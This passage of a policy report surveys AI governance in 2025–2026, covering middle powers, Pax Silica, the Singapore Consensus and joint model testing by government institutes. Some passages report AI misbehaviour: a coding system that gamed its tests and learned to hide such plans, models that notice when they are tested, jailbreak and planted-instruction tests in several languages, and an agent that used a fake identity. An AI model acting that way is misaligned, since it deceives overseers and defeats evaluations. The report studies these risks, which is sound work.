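- The gap between companies and governments. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, less than the major developers spend in a week.
- Disagreement about facts. Trust in science and government has fallen, and developers control most of the evidence about their models.

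Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better-designed summits cannot remove these barriers. A crisis might remove them, partly by weakening those who would normally block a deal. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. The harm had hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place.

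The other two crises did not lead to powerful new international rules. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people but produced no strong system for handling the next pandemic, as governments fought over its origin and competed for vaccines. An AI disaster that hurt one country, or that each side could blame on the other, might well fail to produce such rules too.

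The thesis may also underrate how much the fear of a catastrophe can motivate cooperation before one happens. The American and Chinese talks on an alert system took place without a catastrophe, although that summer's security breaches may have given both sides a mild version of the shock that Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind.

### Governing use instead of development

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers are working on the wrong problem. AI safety campaigners have lobbied them to regulate American developers through market rules, press Washington and Beijing for restraint, and sign treaties. Leicht objects that these efforts all assume middle powers can influence frontier development, which he thinks they cannot do.

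Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act. He considers the safety chapter of its code of practice well made but doubts that the EU could enforce anything burdensome, because a developer could ask the American government for help. He also doubts that the Act's transparency rules add enough to California's to justify the effort. The EU could once export its rules, as it did with data protection, partly because mid-level officials negotiated them while few politicians were watching. Presidents and voters are now watching AI, and he does not expect even a Democratic administration to welcome European control of American companies.

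Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, which gives him some support. But those obligations mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and the Act's transparency rules took effect on schedule in August 2026. The delay is better evidence that the EU's resolve is weak than that it cannot regulate frontier models.

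Leicht also thinks the campaign backfires, because American opponents can dismiss safety measures as European imports and governments elsewhere lose patience with advisers who want them to use their limited influence on a global cause. He credits the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest that real pressure would take a coalition prepared to threaten critical digital infrastructure. But he thinks it would be impossible to win support for that plan, since each member would gain by defecting.

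He would redirect the money and talent to the effects of AI at home. Criminals may target rich countries that have been slow to prepare, so their governments have a selfish reason to pay for defences, and the resulting technology would help others too. Washington could tax AI companies to support displaced workers, but a country where money once paid in wages now goes to American developers could not easily do so. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

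Work on deployment also has a limit, because developers' choices during training determine some dangers. Schwab and colleagues give the example of whether a model can generate sexual images of children. Leicht himself leaves open a "door back" to influence over development if middle powers first become stronger.

### Bargaining power and Pax Silica

In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) treats the episode as a warning to countries that depend on foreign AI and recommends that they build enough capacity of their own to bargain.

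Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the great powers, share resources with other countries, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. Middle powers hold several kinds of asset that they could use:

- Chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan and South Korea supply materials and memory that American companies need.
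- Energy and data centres. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and gained access to advanced models.
- Markets. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, whereas the public money on offer for its planned AI "gigafactories" is at most €10 billion.
- Talent. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain.

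Advocates disagree about how openly to use these assets. The research group Forethought proposes that middle powers use economic and military leverage to stop the United States or China from disempowering them with the help of a superintelligent AI. Brookings prefers joint purchasing, and warns that using chip supplies as pressure would invite the confrontation a sensible strategy should avoid.

The same report contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud. Airbus had a company, capital and binding orders from its first customers. Gaia-X had a standards association, little money and no product that anyone was responsible for, and it never produced a competitor to the American providers. Critics of convening can fairly cite Gaia-X as a warning, although agreeing on test methods takes much less capital than building a cloud company. Brookings estimates that a credible effort in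 industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars, well beyond the funding now expected.

Its example of what happens without such an effort is Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), after France had at first resisted. Brookings infers that middle powers without a framework of their own join one made in Washington by default. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe is in a weak bargaining position because it has no cohesive semiconductor policy.

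The United States has used Pax Silica to shape AI policy as well as supply chains. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which 35 countries signed in June, as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning countries against belonging to both camps. The letter would rule out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, and Brookings fears that the wording could also cover projects among middle powers. Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send the letter or whether it would change the text first, according to The Jerusalem Post.

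In November, officials from ten countries signed a further declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories included Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, which have all hosted important meetings on AI governance. Signing may make it harder for these five to appear neutral to China.

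Pax Silica is itself a convening effort, and its best-known products so far are declarations. It has more influence than most forums because its host controls access to chips and models, but even that control may not keep every partner in the group. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told a panel covered in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would probably come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

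### How defenders of convening reply

Defenders of convening can accept the prisoner's dilemma and still argue that a host is useful. Joint testing and regular reports make breaches easier to discover, which raises *p* and shortens *k*. Chayes and Chayes made this point about treaties in general, arguing that a state that expects to be discovered has less to gain from cheating, even if no one punishes it. This argument holds only to the extent that developers show testers what they are doing.

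The Chatham House study also supports the insurance argument for standing forums, since it found that crises mostly empower institutions that already exist. Similarly, negotiators had drafted limits on a group of greenhouse gases years before political conditions allowed governments to adopt them in 2016.

Leicht's critique applies mainly to attempts to compel American developers. A conference on research priorities does not compel them, nor does a joint test that a developer has agreed to. His own programme depends on cooperation of this kind, since a government cannot prepare its hospitals for AI-assisted cyberattacks without knowing what current models can do. Schwab and colleagues argue that middle powers cannot write binding treaties for frontier laboratories but can build the "operational machinery" around such treaties.

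Bargaining power and convening can also support each other. Countries that want to buy AI jointly must first agree on what to require of suppliers, and Chatham House recommends common procurement standards for that reason. But bargaining and convening take different skills, and a government that threatens to withhold chip-making equipment will find it harder to host both sides soon afterwards. Both research papers argue for bargaining power mainly as a way to get access and choice, so a country could gain much of that power without making any model safer.

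### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to six questions that the record since 2025 can help to answer.

1. Does scientific agreement move research? Defenders expect funders and laboratories to take up priorities that rival countries' scientists have set together. A structural sceptic expects researchers to sign the list and carry on with what their employers pay for.
2. Does technical work outlast politics? Government evaluators may keep testing together when their leaders quarrel, or a change of administration may empty the work of content while the meetings continue.
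3. Do promises harden into duties? The argument about depth predicts that legislators will copy the commitments that cost companies least.
4. Does disclosure change conduct? Published reports could expose weak practice and embarrass a developer into improving it. They could also describe, at length, what the developer was doing already.
5. Does wide endorsement dilute content? Defenders value a text that the United States, China and most other governments will sign, while sceptics suspect that such a text has lost whatever made it demanding.
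6. Can a coalition act without the great powers? Leicht doubts that it can affect frontier development at all, and Brookings thinks it could secure some independence if members committed money and public contracts. Those who favour convening hope that rules agreed by enough other countries would eventually reach American and Chinese developers through their customers.

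## Singapore: agreement among scientists from rival countries

Singapore has twice brought together AI researchers from the United States, China and other countries to agree on which problems in AI safety most need research. Their list, the Singapore Consensus, came out in 2025, and a revised version followed in July 2026. Supporters and sceptics of these meetings disagree about whether such a list changes what researchers do.

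### How the 2025 text came about

The first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place on 26 April 2025, while about 8,500 people were in Singapore for a major machine-learning conference. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) told participants they were there to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research". She also wanted them to discuss how to turn research into policy.

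More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Eight scientists had prepared a consultation draft: Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Canadian institute Mila, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They started from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, and added proposals from existing research agendas, including those of the British AI institute, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

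Participants commented on the draft in writing and in person over several rounds. Two of the five writing coordinators came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's digital policy agency. Bengio and colleagues aimed to record "points of broad consensus". They mention no vote and do not rank the problems, so a "priority" in the Consensus is a topic the group considered worth funding, not one it placed above others. Singapore's AI safety institute posted the text on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting, and described it as a "living document" still open to comment.

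Contributors spoke for themselves and not for their employers, so their participation does not commit OpenAI, Tsinghua or the Japanese government's AI institute to anything. This probably made it easier for people from rival countries to appear together, but it also means no laboratory or ministry has to answer for ignoring the result.

### Assessment, development and control

Bengio and colleagues divided technical safety research into three areas that follow the life of an AI system: assessing its risks, developing it, and controlling it once it is in use. Each later layer of protection is meant to catch what earlier ones miss.

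One problem in risk assessment is how to test a model when the developer and an outside tester don't trust each other. The tester does not want the developer to see the questions in advance, and the developer does not want to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could copy them. Researchers are therefore looking for "double-blind" arrangements in which each side keeps its secret. A second problem is that existing tests often give different results when repeated, or reward skill at taking tests instead of the ability in question. Better measurement would let developers work with smaller safety margins.

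In development, designers find it hard to specify what they want. One AI system found flaws in the way its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Anyone can also retrain models whose weights are publicly downloadable. A few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo their safeguards, and researchers have yet to find protections that last.

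Research on control includes scalable oversight, the attempt to have weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In one version, two capable systems debate before a less capable judge. Bengio and colleagues warn that such methods might not work for systems far beyond human ability, and want researchers to estimate how often each method would fail. A second line of research concerns features built into computer chips that could reveal who is running what, where and on what scale, or block unauthorised jobs. These features might let one country check that another is keeping an agreement, which would address the structural sceptics' main complaint that nobody can detect a broken promise. Engineers have not yet made these features practical.

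The contributors did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some experts think a loss of control over AI within the next several years is implausible, while others think it likely. Both groups can support the same research, since it might settle the question.

### What competitors can afford to share

The Consensus's most original contribution to international cooperation is its account of "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest, even with competitors. Bengio and colleagues compare this to how Boeing and Airbus compete for the same customers but work together on safety information and standards. The Consensus takes the idea from a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and others on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on technical AI safety.

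Knowledge passes the test if sharing it would give a competitor little advantage and would reduce a harm that would hurt everyone. Suppose developer A knows something that would lower the chance of an accident at its rival B by *q*. Such an accident would cost A *L*, because the public would lose trust in AI generally or governments would restrict the whole industry. Sharing the knowledge would also give B a commercial advantage that costs A *e*. A does better to share if *qL* is greater than *e*. If *q* is one percentage point and *L* is $10 billion, A does better to share as long as the lost advantage costs it less than $100 million.

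By this reasoning, developers could share records of serious incidents, or the levels of risk at which they would stop and add safeguards. A company or country that discovered that a new model could help criminals would have a reason to warn others. Bengio and colleagues accept that some safety research may be too sensitive to share, such as techniques that draw out more dangerous capabilities than a model normally shows, because these could help an attacker or a military rival.

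The aviation comparison makes cooperation look easier than it is likely to be. A plane crash is hard to hide, and a treaty obliges governments to investigate it, whereas an AI developer may be the only one that knows about a failure. Safety is also part of what AI companies sell. According to the 2026 text, unreliable and insecure agents are a leading obstacle to adoption, so a company that knows how to make agents dependable has a valuable trade secret. For that kind of research, *e* could be very large.

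The revision is more cautiously worded than the 2025 version, which offered developers a positive reason to share. It mainly emphasizes that sharing carries little risk, describing areas of mutual interest as those in which developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating". It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

### The revision of 2026

The second exchange met on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) attributes the need for an update to rapid progress in capabilities, the expected spread of AI agents, and a growing number of scams, cyberattacks and sexual images made with AI. The exchange produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

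A steering committee of fourteen replaced the original committee of eight. It included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading developers, and four members from Chinese universities and laboratories, up from two. Chinese institutions also gained a larger role in the drafting, as one of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, works for Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing.

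The main structural change is a fourth area, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can absorb AI failures and misuse. In 2025 it was a short subsection at the end of the chapter on control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It includes faster repair of software flaws in critical infrastructure, global screening of synthetic DNA orders, and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also includes monitoring AI use across society, which was previously part of control.

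Other priorities changed with the technology. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with public weights trail the best closed models by only 3 to 12 months, depending on the task. They also give more attention to models that can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, could not treat its results for Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of how the model would behave outside tests, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. This undermines part of the first list, because better tests are of limited use if a model behaves differently while taking them.

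A companion report deals with AI agents and sets out ten principles for managing their risks, grouped by stage:

- Design and development: least privilege (an agent gets only the access that its task requires), traceable identity and auditability.
- Testing and deployment: validated deployment, resilience against attack, and stability when many agents interact.
- Operation: assurance while the agent is running, interruptibility (people can stop it), legibility and human oversight.

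For each of its ten principles, the companion report describes relevant rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and techniques that companies already use. Leading developers supplied information about their own practice. The evidence is uneven, and the authors consider methods for groups of interacting agents much less mature than some others. Still, the companion report is closer to practical guidance than the 2025 list of open research problems, because a company can compare its products with the principles.

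### Who took part

The contributor lists in the two documents show who was willing to be associated with the work, though only as individuals.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Chinese state-backed research bodies | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
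| US federal agencies | None | None |
| Other governments' AI institutes and offices | Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, EU | Britain, Japan, South Korea, EU |
| Other official bodies | OECD, Australia's CSIRO, Singaporean agencies | India's IT ministry, UN Development Programme, Singaporean agencies |

The most important difference is the arrival of Chinese companies. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities and research institutes. A year later, as Bengio and colleagues record, staff from four of China's largest technology companies took part, along with two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises the Chinese government. They joined while Washington and Beijing were building rival groups of partner countries, which gives the neutral-host argument some support.

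Both lists also have important gaps. DeepSeek is on neither list, and xAI is only on the 2025 one. Its sole representative that year, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, was listed in 2026 under the Center for AI Safety. Neither Mistral AI nor Cohere took part under its own name in either year. The American government's AI institute was absent in April 2025 and, after a change of name and mission, again in 2026. Neither list includes an American federal official; the closest is an employee of New York City.

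No Chinese ministry appears either, so the Consensus is an agreement between people in the two countries, not between their governments. But several of the Chinese contributors come from state-backed bodies, while the American ones are almost all academics, company staff or campaigners, so the Chinese government is probably better placed than the US government to hear what its experts agreed to.

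### The International AI Safety Report and its backers

The Consensus is meant to complement the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The Consensus turns the gaps in that evidence into a research agenda, and its chapters correspond to parts of the report.

One example is what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early against an AI risk may waste money on unnecessary or ineffective measures, but a government that waits for proof may act too late. Bengio and colleagues propose that researchers borrow methods from nuclear safety and aviation for estimating the chance of accidents that have never happened. AI developers still rarely use these methods.

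The two documents differ on how many governments back the report. Bengio and colleagues gave the number as 33 in 2025 and as "29 national governments" in 2026, without explaining the lower figure or naming any that had left. Most of the difference probably comes from a change in counting. The advisory panel for the January 2025 report had members nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, a total of 33. If the 2026 figure leaves out the three organisations, the report has lost only one country.

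### Influence and coincidence

The best evidence that the Consensus affected research would be a funder, institute or laboratory naming it as a reason for a decision. The closest example is a remark by Teo at the second exchange, where she welcomed "offers of funding" for projects "prioritised through the Consensus". She did not name the funders, the projects or the amount, and such offers can come to nothing, so her remark shows interest but not yet a change in research.

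Several other developments match the Consensus in subject but have no documented connection with it. AI Singapore, a national research programme, offered up to S$1.2 million per project for work on themes that included the control of AI agents and social resilience. These sound like two of the Consensus's topics, but its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) dates the announcement to 15 April 2025, eleven days before the first exchange. AI Singapore also used "social resilience" to mean protection against misinformation and social division, whereas the Consensus was more concerned with infrastructure and emergencies.

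In January 2026 Singapore announced more than S$1 billion for AI research over five years. The digital ministry's release, MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), lists responsible AI as one of four priorities for basic research, alongside more efficient AI, new methods and general-purpose AI. The release does not mention the Consensus, and Singapore, which wants to be an AI hub, would have spent much of this money anyway.

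An international example is *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals that the Cooperative AI Foundation issued with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and others. It concerns the dangers of many AI agents interacting, which the Consensus also lists. The call draws on work by Allan Dafoe and Lewis Hammond, whom the 2025 Consensus cites on the same subject. Staff from all three named partners had contributed to the Consensus. The Singapore meeting may have led to this overlap, but people who read the same papers could easily have reached the same priorities without it.

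The clearest resemblance in policy came on 28 October 2026, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission hosted by Norway and Finland. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a trial system for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), participating countries would agree on categories of incident, exchange information securely, and find out what works before considering anything larger. Wong wanted the system to cover near misses as well as harm, as aviation does.

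Singaporean officials helped write the Consensus, which contains both the proposal for shared reporting and the comparison with aviation, and they may well have passed the idea on to their prime minister. But aviation is a very common model for incident reporting, and the security breaches at American developers that summer gave every government a new reason to want such a system. Without a statement from someone involved, the connection is only plausible.

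No known public grant, call for proposals, institute agenda or joint Chinese-American project cites the Consensus as its reason. This is weak evidence of failure, since funders often do not explain their priorities and research money takes a year or more to appear. It is still a poor result for an agenda whose stated purpose was to make research more effective.

The list's influence is especially hard to detect because the scientists drew on the existing agendas of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British institute, which were already working on many of the "priorities". If OpenAI now publishes more on overseeing powerful models, it may just be continuing its own plan. Influence would be easier to detect in a neglected topic such as "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a flaw to check whether safety methods can find it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues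 cited a survey that found too little work of this kind. If funding for it has since grown faster than funding for AI safety in general, that would be stronger evidence of the Consensus's influence.

### Whether leaving out policy made agreement easy

Both versions of the Consensus exclude research on AI policy. The Decoder (2025) notes that the first intentionally left out political questions. The scientists did not have to decide who may train a powerful model, which government may inspect it, or what happens to a developer that ignores a warning. A sceptic can reasonably object that they agreed because they avoided everything that divides their countries.

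The breadth of the list supports this objection. Its topics range from the selection of training data to the theory of how rational agents should behave, so almost any safety researcher could find their own work among them. Outsiders can learn little from broad support when supporters give up nothing. An agenda that ranked its problems, or listed work that funders should stop paying for, would have been harder to agree on but more informative.

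The findings of 2026 make the omission look more serious. Bengio and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. They think the science on sexual abuse images is fairly mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. More research will not solve such problems, because they are matters of policy, and someone has to require or persuade companies to use what researchers have already found.

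There is still a good argument for the exclusion. Staff from Huawei or a Chinese state-backed institute could hardly have signed a text on export controls with Americans, and the attempt might have kept them away. The technical list is also more politically significant than it looks. Chips that can verify what a data centre is doing would be important in any arms-control agreement for AI, and clear "red lines" for dangerous capabilities are much of what a regulation would need. Researchers from both countries have now described these subjects as worth working on, which gives diplomats a starting point if their governments ever want an agreement.

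The work has also moved closer to policy. The revised version has a note for officials that sorts the research priorities into seven areas, including cyberattacks, child safety and mental health, and the companion report discusses national rules. The Singaporean government has taken up the political questions itself. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries needed common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) describes the speech as a call for a treaty. Lee reports that two days earlier, at a forum on China, Tan Kiat How argued that governments should agree on the level of capability at which extra safeguards become necessary.

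So the objection is mostly right about the 2025 text but weaker as a criticism of Singapore's strategy. Singapore kept scientists and diplomats apart so that a quarrel between governments would be less likely to end the scientific work. The risk is that nobody connects the two groups. Teo said in 2025 that important research often fails to reach policymakers because the links are too weak. In 2026 she said that the UN Development Programme, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and IMDA were working to connect the exchange with the UN's Global Dialogue, but the United States has rejected that forum.

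### The five tests

The exchange has been held twice, and the second meeting produced more than the first. But Singapore hosted and supported both, so nobody knows whether the work would continue if its government lost interest. A third exchange hosted by another country would be a much better sign that the work will last than another meeting in Singapore.

*Strengthening global AI safety*, an article by staff of the host agency, recommends the Consensus to governments and developers as "a globally aligned research roadmap". The Consensus also offers shared definitions of terms such as "verification" and "control", which researchers had been using in incompatible ways. A common vocabulary is the kind of coordination to expect if the focal-point argument is right, although the Consensus does not claim that its definitions are better than others. So far there is little evidence that people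 outside the process use either the list or the definitions.

The evidence is thinnest on the third test, whether conduct has changed. For the companion report, developers described how they manage the risks of agents, and some may have learned from one another in the process. The only other evidence is Teo's unnamed offers of funding and a series of resemblances.

There is also no sign that anyone checks whether funders and laboratories follow the priorities. In their summary of what changed between the two versions, Bengio and colleagues discuss new capabilities and incidents, but not how much money went to the first set of problems or who worked on them. They could add such a review to a third version with little extra work. It would let outsiders judge whether the list had any influence, without requiring any government to accept an obligation.

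The Consensus has been most successful at working without a great power's government. No American federal agency took part in either year, yet the project grew. It didn't need the US government's consent because the American expertise it relied on came from leading universities and companies, which kept sending people. This would be harder to repeat for work that depends on government cooperation, such as testing unreleased models for their ability to help with weapons, because officials control some of the necessary secrets.

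## Joint testing by government AI institutes

Nine national governments and the EU have public bodies that test AI models, and these bodies have worked together as a network since November 2024. The United States founded the network and changed its AI policy less than three months later. The other members kept testing together, so their record is some evidence of whether technical cooperation can outlast political change.

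### The network and its new name

The US departments of commerce and state launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, its first chair. They agreed to cooperate on safety research, testing methods, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information with other countries, according to NIST's 2024 fact sheet on the launch. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members' institutes as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and minimise harm.

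In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), reporting for MLex, had seen a draft that explained the change as a "re-focus" of priorities.

The British and American governments describe the network's new purpose differently. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the name to "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust in AI "a necessity" and said the network's mission was to make that trust the basis of progress. Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes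 Consensus Areas* (2026) said the United States was taking part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also credited CAISI with founding the network, although the American institute received that name only in June 2025.

Neither government explained why the word "safety" was dropped. The new wording suits both, since a government can measure what a model does whether or not it fears a catastrophe. The change would matter more if the institutes had also stopped testing for dangers, and the joint exercises give some evidence on whether they have.

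### One test in three sets of hands

Teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download, on three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers). Models already scored very highly on two of these, but the teams were more interested in comparing their methods than in learning about Llama. Their results appear in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

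One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. Each team showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. The model answered 89.9 percent of the problems correctly in Singapore's run, 94.8 percent in the British run and 96.4 percent in the American run. The Singaporean and American results differed even though both teams used the same eight examples.

The teams exchanged code and read each other's transcripts. They traced the gap to the maximum length of the model's output and to how the software picked out the final answer. If the length limit is too low, a model can run out of space before it reaches its answer, and the software will mark the problem wrong. Once the teams had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent and its error rate fell from 10.1 to 3.8 percent, so more than 60 percent of the mistakes it first recorded came from the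 test rather than the model.

The teams also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, to see how often the model would make something up. The score, called F1, combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall *R* (how much of the right answer the model gives):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the right answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris France", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. A prompt that asks for short answers can therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading comprehension.

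The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them, and the model scored 82.7. None of the teams had made a mistake this time. The British result is closer to what a casual user might get, and the American result is closer to the best the model can do.

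Such a difference could decide a regulatory case. If a law required a score of 80, the same model would pass the American test and fail the other two. In a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, where a higher score means a more dangerous model, the basic prompt would make the model look safer than it is.

The Americans ran the last benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, but the solved examples were in English in every language's test, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed help from native speakers.

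### Ten languages, February 2025

The network published its next exercise at the Paris summit. Singapore and Japan led the work on languages, and Britain led a smaller part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report on the language work.

The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore used them to test two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had another AI model judge whether each response was acceptable. People who knew the languages then checked its judgments.

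Human evaluators judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1 percent of the time and the other's 73.7 percent. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaks. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

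The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. It often detected a warning at the start of a response but missed the harmful advice that followed. In one French test, a model was instructed not to reveal the password "Delta012". It replied that it could not give the password, but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge classified this reply as keeping the password secret.

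Translation caused other problems. The Canadian institute judged Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright there since 2016, so a prompt about copying the poem illegally was not a valid test. One model also answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

The British institute ran more than 130,000 attempts for the cybersecurity strand. The members had learned from the pilot and agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved time when they compared results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against taking either set of results as a sign that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

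### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise, on AI agents, was the largest. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led those on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

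An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, resisted a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or file, or handled an ambiguous task without leaking anything. The stronger agent passed an average of 46 percent of the tasks across the languages, and the weaker one 23 percent. These rates are far below those for conversation, but they partly reflect competence, because an agent that could not operate a tool also failed. Execution failures affected about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English.

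The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23 and 28 percent of cases, a worse result than the single judge's in February. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents also identified the test as a simulation. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a social security number, though its output included a warning that such exercises should be used responsibly.

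In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU tested two models on hacking tasks, varying one setting at a time. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into software bugs in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but a tester who did not read the transcripts might have underestimated what the agents could do.

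| Exercise | Led by | Models | What the institutes tested | American part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, knowledge in fourteen languages | Joint leader; ran the model |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Comments and analysis on cybersecurity |
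| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Anonymous, open and closed | Fraud and leaks by agents in nine languages; cybersecurity | None |

### Singapore and South Korea repeat the experiment

After the July exercise, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes looked more closely at ordinary office tasks in which nobody attacks the agent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which an agent had to complete a task such as welcoming a new employee, processing a refund or publishing a blog post. The agent had access to more personal or confidential data than it needed, and it usually had a written policy on what it could share.

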